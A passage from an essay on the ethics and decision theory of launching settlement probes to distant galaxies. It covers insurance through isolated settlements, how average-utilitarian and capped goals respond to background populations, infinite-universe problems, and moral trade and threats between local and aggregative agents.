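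In Ord's model, the risk eventually rises because any planet can destroy all the others. Isolated groups couldn't destroy each other, so the agent could in principle have many separate groups of about six planets. But a group with a risk of seven in a million per century would last only about 14 million years on average, far less than the 22-billion-year journey to a galaxy 12 billion light years away. Isolated groups would be useless as insurance if they and the craft that founded them were so unlikely to last that long.

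Each group must therefore become safer over time. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that anything with a constant risk each year will almost certainly fail eventually, but that a steadily falling risk can add up to a finite total. In one of its examples, the total risk over an infinite future equals two and a half years of risk at the starting level. If a group of planets began with Ord's risk of seven in a million per century and reduced it by one part in 100,000 every century, it would have about an even chance of surviving forever, the same chance that each settlement had in the worked example.

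Adding backups within a group can also reduce its risk. Ord notes that, against independent failures, the number of backups need only grow very slowly, as the logarithm of time. Suppose each planet has an even chance of failing in any century, and the survivors always replace those that failed. If a group grew logarithmically from 20 planets after 1,000 centuries to 60 after a billion centuries, and kept growing that way, its chance of ever losing all of them after the first 1,000 centuries would be about 0.1%. Replacing failed planets requires contact, however, so the agent should want contact within each group but not between groups.

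### When another launch isn't worth it

In the example of the ten connected settlements, the agent would stop after 23 isolated launches if each one used resources that the agent valued at one-billionth as much as success. The first launch lowers the chance of total failure by about half a percentage point, and each later launch lowers it by half as much as the one before. The 23rd lowers it by about 1.3 billionths, which is enough to justify the resources, but the 24th would lower it by only about 0.65 billionths, which is not.

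An aggregative agent would keep expanding, because its 24th settlement adds as much value as its first. If each settlement took the same relative amount of resources, the agent would stop only when it ran out of suitable galaxies, and billions are within range.

The threshold agent's stopping point doesn't depend much on the cost of a launch. If launches were a thousand times cheaper, it would make about ten more. If each isolated settlement had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, at the original launch cost, it would make about 9,300 launches, which is still less than a millionth of the number of galaxies a fast civilisation could settle. But if launches cost it nothing, it would never have a reason to stop, because each one would still halve the remaining risk.

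The calculation also assumes that isolated settlements fail independently, which they might not if they all use the same design. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that every probe carries the same hidden flaw, which would eventually destroy every settlement. Ten connected and ten isolated settlements would then have a 0.101% chance of total failure instead of 0.001%. Adding more settlements could not bring that chance below 0.1%.

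Archivists have the same problem with computer storage. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* finds that additional copies add little reliability if they don't fail independently. In its simplified model, each additional copy multiplies the rate of data loss by

repair time / (α × average time between faults),

where α is 1 if faults are independent and smaller if one fault makes others likely to follow. If a disk fails every 100,000 hours on average and takes 10 hours to repair, an additional independent copy makes data loss 10,000 times rarer. If α is one-thousandth, it makes data loss only ten times rarer.

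A second probe design would reduce the risk of failure more than further copies of the first. If two designs each had an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. Once the agent had enough settlements of the first design, adding a second would be worth the resources needed for almost a million launches. An aggregative agent might prefer to copy its best design everywhere, but this agent has good reason to use a worse one for some settlements. It could even tolerate settlers whose values drift, if all it wants is for some civilisation to survive.

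### Harm that leaves home early

Isolation also takes time to become complete. Like an order from home, a disaster that spreads at the speed of light can reach a galaxy 12 billion light years away if it starts within about 5.5 billion years. Hostile machines travelling at 0.9c would have to leave within about 3.7 billion years to reach it.

In the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jelle Donders suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at close to the speed of light might escape each other's disasters for good. Dan Keys replied that speeds don't simply add. Two probes that each leave home at 0.7c move apart at only about 0.94c relative to each other, so light from one can still catch the other. The expansion of the universe does eventually separate them. Keys cited a chatbot's estimate of about 20 billion years, but the answer depends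 on whether the probes slow down and where they stop. On Olson's travel budget, two crews that averaged 0.7c would lose touch if they settled more than 4.8 billion light years from home in opposite directions, which would take about nine billion years, though both could still send a message home.

The delay makes the insurance much less effective. Suppose the 1% disaster starts at home and is equally likely to begin at any time in the next 100 billion years. The chance that it begins early enough to destroy settlements 12 billion light years away is about 0.055%, about fifty times the 0.001% risk in the table. For settlements 16 billion light years away, it is only about 0.006%. But if most of the danger comes in the first few hundred million years, when a civilisation first tries out its most powerful technologies, even the farthest settlements would offer little protection. The agent would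 do better to make home safer first, or at least to postpone its most dangerous experiments.

### If the survivor has to be at home

If the agent instead wants at least one settlement to survive in its home galaxy, survivors beyond the reply limit don't count towards its goal, and they can never come back to help. The agent should therefore make none of the 23 launches it would have made if survival anywhere were enough.

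Settlements closer to home could still act as backups. If everyone at home died, settlers elsewhere could notice that the signals had stopped and send a craft to resettle the home galaxy. The trip out and the trip back each use R/v of the travel budget, and the last signal from home uses R. If the disaster happens just as the settlers arrive, the greatest distance from which they could come back is therefore

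R = v·Rmax / (2 + v).

At 0.9c, this is about 5.2 billion light years. But settlers who could come back to rescue home could also attack it, or spread a disaster that began among them. If Ord's model is roughly right, an agent with this goal would want only a few such backups, and might leave most of the galaxies inside its reply limit unsettled.

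## Does it matter how much value already exists elsewhere in the universe?

In a finite universe, an aggregative agent, which adds up value everywhere, can ignore whatever exists beyond its reach, but an agent whose goal has a global cap or depends on an average has to take it into account. If what exists elsewhere is large or uncertain enough, many of these other agents would still settle distant galaxies for nearly the same reasons as an aggregative one. An infinite universe is a problem even for the aggregative agent, because adding a galaxy to an infinite total does not make the total larger.

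Suppose aliens whom we can never affect have produced a million units of value, and a settlement would add ten. An aggregative agent values the settlement at ten whether or not the aliens exist, so they don't affect its decision to launch. If the agent's score stops rising at 500, the settlement is worth ten without the aliens and nothing with them. An agent that wants the average life to be as good as possible needs to know how many aliens there are and how well they live.

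### How averages turn into sums

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) imagine ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We could raise them all to 2, or we could create new people with a welfare of 1.5. An average utilitarian prefers to help the existing people, no matter how many new ones we could create, because adding new people can never bring the average above 1.5. An agent like this would seem to have little interest in filling distant galaxies.

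But suppose we also count just four billion past animals whose welfare averaged zero. Raising the ten billion people's welfare to 2 then gives an overall average of about 1.43, while creating a trillion new people gives about 1.49, so the average utilitarian now prefers to create the new people.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that this happens generally. As the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank any two options by a sum, in which each life counts for its welfare minus the background average. Suppose 10²⁰ lives averaging 2 exist whatever the agent does, and a settlement would add n lives at 5. The average becomes (2 × 10²⁰ + 5n) / (10²⁰ + n), which is an increase of

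3n / (10²⁰ + n).

When n is much smaller than 10²⁰, this is about 3n/10²⁰. A million new lives raise the average by 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and two million raise it by twice as much. These changes are tiny, but the agent also divides the cost of the launch by 10²⁰, so their size is no reason not to launch.

The same result holds for "variable value" views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows. Several egalitarian views also turn into sums that give extra weight to people who are worse off. One exception is a view that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person ranked just below. When the background population is large, this view can imply that adding one excellent life makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it, which Tarsney and Thomas say "seems crazy".

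They also work out how much an average utilitarian should sacrifice for a large future population. In their example, ten billion people are alive now with a welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2 will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a 50% chance of happening. The arithmetic would be the same if those people's existence depended on the success of a space mission. The table, calculated from their figures, shows the smallest increase in the chance of success that would justify a 2% loss of welfare for everyone alive now.

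| Background lives, averaging zero | Improvement needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 100 |
| 10¹³ | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion |

With 10²⁰ background lives, the average utilitarian is almost exactly as willing to make the sacrifice as someone who just adds up welfare.

### How many other lives are there?

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, by assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year. A similar calculation gives at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years. These numbers shrink if a mouse counts for less than a person, but weighting the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons still leaves the equivalent of about 10¹³ people.

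These numbers are large compared with the present human population but small compared with that of a settled galaxy. If people live for a century, the flourishing galaxy described earlier, with ten billion people around each of ten billion stars for a billion years, would contain 10²⁷ lives, two million times the number of vertebrates. If Earth's animals were the whole background and their average welfare were zero, one such galaxy with a welfare of 5 would raise the overall average to 4.9999975. A second galaxy would raise the average by about one four-millionth as much as the first.

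The average utilitarian might still launch the second mission, because the resources used would lower the average by even less. But the agent would refuse to create settlers with an expected welfare of even 4.99, who would be almost as happy as everyone in the first galaxy, because they would pull the average down.

Aliens could make the background much larger. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe is at least 154 times the size of the region we can reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be out of reach. If other civilisations fill the rest of the universe about as densely as we could fill our part, even settling every reachable galaxy would change the average in proportion to the number of new lives, to within 1%. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this than in their count of animals, because nobody has found any aliens.

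How well the background population lives matters as much as its size. If the population is mostly small animals that die young, Tarsney and Thomas think its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it is mostly advanced civilisations, the average could be almost anything. An average utilitarian would have reason not to create a galaxy of people with welfare of 9 if the background average were 10, but if that average were −1, they would have reason to create a galaxy of people at −0.5, whose lives would be slightly worse than nothing.

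These results are hard to accept. People often favour average utilitarianism because they want to avoid the "Repugnant Conclusion", that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than any utopia. Tarsney and Thomas show that, with a suitable background population, average utilitarianism can still imply that adding many lives barely worth living is better than adding the utopia. With a different background population, it can imply that adding miserable lives is better than adding a larger number of happy ones.

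Others can also manipulate an average utilitarian, whose choices depend on the welfare of distant strangers. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy wants to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans could breed vast numbers of tiny animals with bland lives and send us the evidence. With the background average now close to zero, we would start maximising total welfare in our own galaxy. In the 2020 preprint of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, they add that this might not work if the universe already contained so many other lives that the animals hardly affected the average.

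The trick requires contact, so settlers beyond the reply limit could never use it on those at home. Those at home could still use it on the settlers, because messages sent early enough would reach them.

### The small chance of being alone

So far we have assumed that the size of the background is known. When it is uncertain, an agent that maximises the expected average focuses mostly on the possibility that the background is small, because it can change the average most in that case.

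Suppose there is a 99% chance that 10⁴⁰ aliens exist with an average welfare of 2, and a 1% chance that Earth's animals are the only others. Adding a galaxy of 10²⁷ people at 5 would raise the average by 3 × 10⁻¹³ in the first case and by almost 5 in the second. Almost all of the expected gain therefore comes from the 1% chance that the universe is otherwise empty. The agent should plan as if it were nearly alone, which again makes it reluctant to add settlers at 4.99.

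Tarsney and Thomas's result about expected value avoids this because it applies only when the agent is certain that the background is large. They also mention another way to handle risk, dividing the expected total welfare by the expected number of lives. The crowded possibility then largely determines the result because it contains nearly all the lives, and each new person counts for about 3 again. Philosophers have not settled on a rule for average utilitarians facing risk, and here the choice of rule matters more than any likely discovery about aliens.

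### A cap on the whole universe's value

Let B be the background value, T the cap, and x the value that a settlement would add. If B is already at or above T, the settlement adds nothing to the agent's score. If B falls short of T by at least x, it adds the full x. It adds only part of x if B lies in the gap between T − x and T. When x is small compared with the uncertainty about B, the chance of landing in that gap is tiny, and the expected gain is about

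x × (the chance that B is below T).

If that chance is 10%, the agent values a distant galaxy at a tenth of the aggregative figure, which hardly affects the decision. On the earlier figures, a launch that used one year of life was worthwhile at a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of success. Even if the agent counted that year at its full value, the break-even chance would rise only to 1 in 10²⁸.

An agent with a capped goal usually would not count the full loss from a launch. The resources used for the launch could have supported lives at home, but those lives also add to the score only if B is below the cap. The 10% chance of that multiplies both sides of the launch test by a tenth, which leaves the aggregative rule, p × g > c. The 10% matters only if the launch sacrifices something outside the capped goal, such as a promise to leave space untouched.

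If B is certain to exceed the cap by a wide margin, both sides are zero, so this goal gives the agent no reason to launch, to save the resources, or to do anything else.

An agent with a global cap should also consider how empty space would be if the cap were unmet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that flourishing civilisations are common, in which case they have met the cap and taken half of the distant galaxies. There is a 10% chance that they are rare, in which case the cap is unmet and every galaxy is free. If a mission to an occupied galaxy achieves nothing, an aggregative agent expects an average of 0.55 galaxies from each mission that arrives safely. The capped agent expects only 0.1, because a galaxy adds value for it only if the cap is unmet. But the resources the mission uses are also worth only a tenth as much to the capped agent. Relative to those resources, the mission is almost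 twice as valuable to the capped agent, because every galaxy is free in the only case it cares about.

Uncertainty about how many flourishing galaxies exist elsewhere can also make an agent with an all-or-nothing goal value extra galaxies in proportion to their number. Suppose the agent scores 1 if the universe contains at least 500,000 flourishing galaxies and 0 otherwise, and it thinks the number elsewhere is equally likely to be anything from zero to a million. Adding one galaxy changes the score only if the number elsewhere is exactly 499,999, so it raises the chance of success by about one in a million. Adding ten raises it by about ten in a million.

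MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, reaches a similar conclusion about views that cap the value of the whole universe. Humanity can make only a small difference to such a large total, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so these views are approximately linear in practice.

A nearly straight line can still be flat, though. If others have certainly exceeded a hard cap, more galaxies add nothing to the score. A score that approaches its ceiling without reaching it keeps rising. Suppose every thousand flourishing galaxies halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. If the background already contains 100,000 of them, one more adds about 10⁻³⁰ times as much as it would in an empty universe. The value given up to launch shrinks by the same factor, so the agent should launch whenever an aggregative agent would. If the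 agent gives even a 1% chance to the universe being otherwise empty, nearly all its reason to act comes from that possibility.

### A cap on the difference one makes

A cap could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. The aliens' value would then be irrelevant, because it is the same with or without us. But the case for further settlement would also soon disappear. If the cap were one flourishing galaxy, a civilisation that had filled the Milky Way would gain nothing from a second galaxy except insurance against losing the first, even if the universe were otherwise empty.

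Such a cap is appealing partly because simply adding up value leads to a conclusion about gambles that most people would find absurd. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how good a future is by finding an equally good gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If value simply adds up, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. It would then be no better than a 1 in 20 billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. A low cap on the difference humanity makes avoids this conclusion.

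The cap also has odd effects, which depend on how it applies to bad things. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is more natural to bound the good and the bad separately and then combine them. In their model, a future can lose half its potential value if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes to something bad.

An agent that caps good and bad separately soon gains little from settling more good galaxies, but it can still lose a lot from a bad one. Suppose each flourishing galaxy halves the remaining distance to the cap on good, and each bad galaxy does the same for the cap on bad. After 30 flourishing galaxies, the next one adds about a billionth as much as the first did, while the first bad galaxy would still count in full. The agent should therefore refuse to settle another galaxy unless a good outcome is about a billion times as likely as an equally large bad one, and nobody could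 be that confident about settlers beyond the reply limit. This asymmetry disappears if the agent subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that version has other problems that make it quite implausible.

In *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024), Hilary Greaves, MacAskill, Thomas and Andreas Mogensen raise a more general objection to caring about the difference one makes oneself. They argue that wanting to make a difference is not the same as benevolence, which is a desire for the world to be better. Combined with an aversion to risk, the desire to make a difference can lead people to choose what is worse for the world.

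A cap on the difference an agent counts itself as making leaves it averse to risk, since big successes count for less than their full size. Suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to be empty, and worth 0, or inhabited, and worth 10. Our settlers would make an empty galaxy worth 11, but would cause a disaster in an inhabited one that leaves it worth only 1. Staying at home gives an even chance of 0 or 10, and launching gives an even chance of 1 or 11, so launching offers the world better prospects. But launching makes a difference of either +11 or −9. If the agent caps the difference at +5, the average is −2, so it stays at home.

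One could defend the agent by saying that no success elsewhere can make up for the wrong of wrecking an inhabited galaxy. But that is a reason to avoid doing harm, and it applies whether or not the value of doing good is capped.

Groups of such agents can do much worse. Suppose each of a thousand civilisations can either settle one galaxy for certain or take a 10% chance of settling a hundred. If each places no extra value on making a difference of more than one galaxy, they all choose the certain option and settle a thousand galaxies between them. If they had all gambled independently, they would have settled ten thousand on average, and the chance of settling fewer than a thousand would have been less than 1 in 10³⁰. They would have gambled if they had instead shared a cap on the total, set at, say, a million galaxies.

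### Counting only what one can affect

An agent can also keep distant strangers from influencing its decision by leaving them out of its goal. It would apply its rule only to lives its actions could still affect, meaning those in its reachable region. Tarsney and Thomas call this a causal domain restriction and take the idea from Bostrom.

A goal restricted to what the agent can affect is very different from a goal about a fixed home region. People at home can affect the no-reply region, so it counts in full at the time of launch. For an aggregative agent in a finite universe, the restriction changes nothing, because the lives it leaves out are the same whichever option the agent chooses. For an average utilitarian, it removes past animals and unreachable aliens, who make up most of the background population that made averages behave like sums.

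Tarsney and Thomas object that the restriction gives up the attractive idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. It is harder to explain why an act should count as good because it improves the part of the world in the agent's future, even though it makes the whole worse.

They also show that it can bring agents with the same values into conflict. Their example has an earlier agent and a later one, such as the person who launches a craft and the leader of the settlers who arrive in it. Both want the highest average welfare among the lives they can affect.

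- The launcher chooses between one life at 0, which ends before the settlers arrive, and one life at −1, which begins after they arrive.
- The leader then chooses between creating three people at 5 and creating one person at 6.

If the launcher picks the life at 0, it is over by the time the leader decides. The leader ignores it and creates one person at 6 rather than three at 5, because 6 is the higher average. The launcher, who counts both lives, sees an average of 3. If the launcher picks the life at −1, the leader has to count it. Three people at 5 then give an average of 3.5, while one person at 6 gives 2.5, so the leader creates the three. Since 3.5 is better than 3, the launcher chooses to create the miserable life.

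Both the launcher and the leader would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for the launcher and 5 for the leader. They don't get it, even though they share the same theory and information. Tarsney and Thomas conclude more generally in their preprint that an earlier agent has an incentive to push important events into the future of later agents, even at some loss of welfare, so that the later agents will take those events into account.

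Under the reply limit, people at home also lose the ability to affect the settlement. Six billion years after a craft leaves for a galaxy 12 billion light years away, nothing sent from home could catch it. People at home would then have to leave the settlers out of their count, even though the craft would still be on its way. If their goal had a cap that the settlement was meant to fill, they would find the cap unfilled and launch another craft to somewhere they could still affect. Their descendants could do the same a few billion years later. By following the same rule, these generations would together settle far more than any of them thought necessary.

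The restriction also leaves some of the background in place. Tarsney and Thomas point out that most of our choices barely change how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century. That leaves at least 10¹⁴ vertebrates that the agent could affect in principle but will not affect in practice. For a launch that uses only a few seconds of a star's output, almost the entire future of the home civilisation is background too.

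### If the universe is infinite

The rule p × g > c came from subtracting the background value from both sides of the launch test, which works if that value is finite. If the universe contains infinitely many happy lives, the total is infinite with or without the settlement, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. If it also contains infinitely many miserable lives, there may be no total at all.

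If the universe already contains infinite value and an agent can make only a finite difference to it, an agent that cares about the total should be indifferent between all its options. It would have no more reason to settle a galaxy than to destroy one. Bostrom examines this problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). The possibility of infinite value is hard to dismiss, since astronomers have found no sign that space curves back on itself, and the universe is infinite in many models of its early history.

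The same problem arises for a capped goal, such as ensuring that at least one civilisation lasts until the stars burn out. In an infinite universe with endless variation, some civilisation will almost certainly last that long whatever the agent does, so founding isolated settlements for this purpose would be pointless.

One way to fix this for the aggregative agent is to compare outcomes person by person before adding anything up. In the preprint, Tarsney and Thomas describe a version suggested by Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne. It subtracts each person's welfare in one outcome from their welfare in the other, counting someone who does not exist as zero, and then adds up the differences. Unreachable aliens are the same in both outcomes, so they contribute nothing. The total is the settlers' welfare minus the welfare given up at home, so a galaxy in the no-reply region has its full value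 again.

Another repair adds up the value inside a limited region, such as a sphere, and then lets the region grow. One outcome is better than another if it has more value in every sphere beyond a certain size. A sphere centred on home with a radius of 10 billion light years would include the cost of a launch, c, but not the gain, g, from a settlement 12 billion light years away, so staying at home would seem better. In every sphere large enough to include both, a successful launch is ahead by g − c. Centring the spheres on the settlement would give the same result, so the no-reply region again counts in full.

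An agent can also use a growing sphere to calculate average value per galaxy, but basing the launch decision on that average would be a mistake. One more flourishing galaxy doesn't change the average over an infinite universe, so the agent would still be indifferent about whether to launch.

Average utilitarians face this difficulty, and Tarsney and Thomas propose a solution. An agent that can affect only finitely many lives in an infinite universe has reached the limit described in their theorem. It should therefore value each new life at its welfare minus the background average, then add up these values. In the earlier example, each settler with a welfare of 5 would still count for 3 against a background average of 2, although no finite number of settlers could change the overall average. This method requires a meaningful average for an infinite population. Averaging over a growing sphere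 might provide one, as long as the average converges and does not depend on where the sphere is centered.

The remaining repair is to count only what the agent can affect, including everything in the no-reply region. If dark energy keeps a constant density, the region the agent can affect contains a finite amount of matter, so the total should be finite too. This repair gives an aggregative agent the same answer as the other two, but it brings back the conflicts between earlier and later generations for an agent with a cap or an average.

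All three repairs give a clear answer only because the launch makes a finite difference, and whether it does depends on the cosmology. If dark energy weakens enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, a craft that leaves today could start a chain of settlements that never ends. If some of those settlements flourished and others were miserable, the good and bad differences could each add up to infinity, and their combined total could depend on the order in which they were added. Within a growing sphere, launching might come out better at one size and worse at the next, and keep switching forever. The region the agent could affect would also be infinite.

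The agent cannot dismiss this possibility as unlikely, because a 1% chance of infinite value has the same expected value as a 50% chance. Even a small probability of unlimited reach would therefore outweigh every finite consideration in the launch test.

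## Can agents with different goals gain by dividing near and distant space between them?

Yes, if they value near and distant space differently. A galaxy beyond the reply limit is worth nothing to an agent that cares only about home, but an agent that adds up value everywhere wants it as much as any other galaxy. If both have a claim to it, the first can trade its share for resources at home. Two agents that both want as much of the universe as possible have less to offer each other, and threats could destroy more value than trade creates. Agents that can never communicate might also cooperate, but only if a disputed theory of rational choice is right.

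### One hundred galaxies

Suppose two agents share 100 equal galaxies, one of which is home. The local agent wants as much of the home galaxy as it can get, and the aggregative agent values every galaxy equally. If they split each galaxy evenly, the local agent has half of the home galaxy and the aggregative agent has the equivalent of 50 galaxies. If the local agent instead trades its half of the 99 distant galaxies for the other half of the home galaxy, it has all of the home galaxy and the aggregative agent has 99 galaxies. Each then has about twice as much of what it wants.

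*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other thinks is important. Ord also includes trades between people who hold the same view but apply it to themselves, such as two mothers who each put their own family first. Two agents that each care only about their own home galaxy could trade in the same way.

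Ord compares every possible deal with the default, which is what would happen without a deal. Nobody freely accepts a deal that is worse for them than the default. In the example, the local agent could get anything from half of home to all of it, which would leave the aggregative agent with between 99.5 and 99 galaxies. Giving up the other half of home would reduce the aggregative agent's gain by only about 1%, so it has little reason to haggle.

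The gains are more unequal if the aggregative agent starts with only 1% of every galaxy. Trade could still increase its holdings from the equivalent of one galaxy to 99, but the local agent would gain only the remaining 1% of home. The local agent might hold out for more, such as labour or a share of the energy that nearby settlements send back.

Some goods can't be split. If the two agents can build only one reliable probe, they could toss a coin to decide whether it founds a defensive outpost near home or a settlement beyond the reply limit. Ord suggests lotteries like this for one-off choices, but finds that a side payment usually leaves both parties better off. Here the aggregative agent could take the probe and give the local agent part of its own share of home.

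The example assumes that all 99 distant galaxies are useless to the local agent, which is true only if they are beyond its reply limit. A more realistic bargain would give the local agent everything inside the limit and the aggregative agent everything outside it. For craft that travel at close to the speed of light, about 2.5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are inside the limit. Replacing an equal split with this bargain would increase the local agent's share from 1.25 billion useful galaxies to 2.5 billion, and the aggregative agent's from 10 billion to 17.5 billion.

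With slow craft, this division would give the aggregative agent less than an equal split would. At a tenth of the speed of light, only a quarter of the galaxies that anyone could settle are beyond the limit. The division matches an equal split at about 26% of the speed of light. Below that speed, the local agent would also have to trade away some galaxies inside its limit. It might well agree, since each additional galaxy probably helps home less than the one before.

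An agent whose goal has a threshold could also sell most of its claims. For example, the agent that wanted 23 isolated settlements as insurance could keep 23 distant galaxies and sell the rest.

### Why a local agent might help with the launch

Trade gives a local agent a reason to claim galaxies it doesn't want, and even to build the craft that will settle them. In the launch test, g is then the value of the payment at home, and p is the chance that the buyer pays. The settlement itself adds nothing to the local agent's score, so if the buyer pays in advance, the agent has no reason to care whether the craft arrives.

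The buyer should therefore inspect the craft before it leaves, because a local agent that sells launches could save resources by leaving out shielding or spare parts. The buyer could also hold back part of the payment until the craft reports that it is working. If the craft travels at close to the speed of light, its report from a million light years away would reach home about two million years after launch. But no payment can depend on a successful landing beyond the reply limit.

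An agent that buys distant space also has to offer the seller resources that can reach home. These could be its share of the home galaxy, work done before departure, or energy from settlements close enough to send it back. It can't promise a tenth of what its settlers produce in a galaxy 12 billion light years away, because none of that could get back.

### What the bargain needs

A claim to a galaxy is worth trading for only if the other agent can't take the galaxy without it. The local agent can't guard a galaxy in the no-reply region from home, so its claim is only as strong as its control over launches. That control may be weak, because launches take so little energy. An aggregative agent with its own collectors might launch without giving the local agent anything in return.

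Buyers also need a shared record of who owns what. Without one, a local agent could sell the same galaxy to several buyers. Their settlers might discover the fraud when they met but could never report it.

Ord uses the term "factual trust" for confidence that the other side is keeping its promises. He suggests occasional checks, legal penalties, and escrow, in which each party deposits money that it loses if it breaks the deal. Repeated dealings also help, because a party that cheats loses later trades. Two agents could therefore exchange a few galaxies at a time for a few star systems at home, instead of trading everything at once.

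An aggregative agent may be an especially unreliable partner. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter), an agent should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it wouldn't harm the agent's reputation. An aggregative agent that already has 99 galaxies could get a hundredth by seizing the home galaxy. Its settlers beyond the reply limit can never return to seize it, so the local agent would mainly need protection from aggregative agents that stay behind or settle nearby.

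Conditions on what settlers do after they arrive are much harder to enforce. Suppose the seller also cares about what happens in distant space and insists that the settlers never harm any animals they find. It can inspect their instructions and refuse to let the craft leave, but it can't see whether they obey or whether their goals later drift. The seller should therefore decide at launch whether the craft is acceptable, and estimate how likely the settlers are to keep any promise about later conduct.

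Ord's other requirement, counterfactual trust, is even harder to meet. Victoria needs to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Similarly, a buyer of distant galaxies should ask whether the local agent would have settled them if it hadn't been paid to stay away. A purely local agent wouldn't have, so the buyer would be paying for galaxies it could have had for free.

This gives the local agent a reason to pretend that it wants them, or to send probes just to strengthen its claim. Ord describes a similar problem, in which someone who doesn't care about animals starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. One remedy is to give everyone an equal share of distant space at the start, whatever they plan to do with it. Nobody could then get a larger share by inventing plans, and the local agent would have a share of its own to trade.

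A trade that suits both parties can be bad for others. The galaxies they divide may already have inhabitants, and other people at home might want distant space left untouched. Ord thinks harm to third parties is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part in moral trade, but inhabitants of the no-reply region could not take part before the craft left.

People at home who oppose settlement could at least bid for the same claims. They could also make a deal with its supporters. In Ord's example, Rebecca and Christopher plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Similarly, if one group planned to launch probes and another planned to use as many resources intercepting them, both might prefer to use those resources to make home safer.

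### When both sides want as much as possible

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes a bargain much like the one with 100 galaxies. Most people turn the Milky Way into a fairly ordinary utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians settle every other accessible galaxy. Both groups get a future they consider close to the best possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some reasons for trade to remain even in a technologically mature society. Groups may still prefer different locations or different kinds of planet, and some will want resources sooner than others. They may also differ in their tolerance for risks that no technology can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group could sell its claim to such a galaxy to a group willing to take the risk.

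Trade helps much less when both parties have steady returns, as aggregative agents do. If two such agents want to use galaxies for different purposes, each can gain a galaxy only at the other's expense. They can both do better only if the same galaxy can serve both purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom, who could together create a society that is both blissful and wise.

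If that society were 90% as good as the ideal by both standards, filling all 100 galaxies with it would be worth 90 galaxies to each group, compared with 50 from an equal split. Both groups gain from the compromise only if it is more than half as good as each group's ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that views with steady returns will often be this compatible, because each view probably has a very specific best use of resources.

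The table shows the value to each agent of an equal split of the 100 galaxies and of the best trade.

| First agent wants | Second agent wants | Equal split | Best trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of home | As many galaxies as possible | Half of home; 50 galaxies | All of home; 99 galaxies |
| All of home | All of one other galaxy | Half of each | All of each |
| All of home | All of home, for an incompatible use | Half each | No improvement |
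| Bliss in every galaxy | Wisdom in every galaxy | 50 each | 90 each, if a society can be 90% as good for both |
| Worship of one god in every galaxy | Worship of another god in every galaxy | 50 each | No improvement |

The last row adapts another of their examples. Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, so neither has much to offer the other. Both could gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Having similar goals may therefore make it harder for two agents to trade.

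After trading with local agents, the aggregative agents would also have to divide distant space among themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with steady returns as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would then make up about 1% of the people with steady returns. If local agents sold all 99 distant galaxies and each buyer got an equal share, altruists would get only about one galaxy in total.

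An early bargain could divide space more easily than a late one. Someone who bargains today might be content with a good life at home. Once people are extremely rich, though, they may have met their easily satisfied wants and be left mainly with wants that grow steadily with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such people would be much harder to satisfy. But some people who sold their galaxies early might later wish they had kept them.

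Still, giving easily satisfied groups what they want would use very little space. If a thousand groups each wanted their own galaxy, they would take one twenty-millionth of the reachable galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should aim for such an arrangement, partly because nobody knows which moral view is right.

Politics could prevent such a division. A majority that cared only about home might ban distant launches to avoid some tiny local risk, and the minority would lose nearly everything it valued. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that majorities may ban things that only minorities especially value. They also worry that a few people could gain so much power that most moral views would have nobody to bargain for them.

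### Threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the main danger in bargaining is that one party can threaten to do something the other hates. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat a large number of them. Even if he gives her the resources and she never carries out the threat, he may think the world would have been better without her.

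A local agent is well placed to make such threats because it doesn't care what happens in distant galaxies. It could threaten to send out a probe that would fill a distant galaxy with suffering. Carrying out the threat would use few resources, and if the galaxy were beyond the reply limit, the result could never harm home. The aggregative agent could make the local agent worse off only by harming home.

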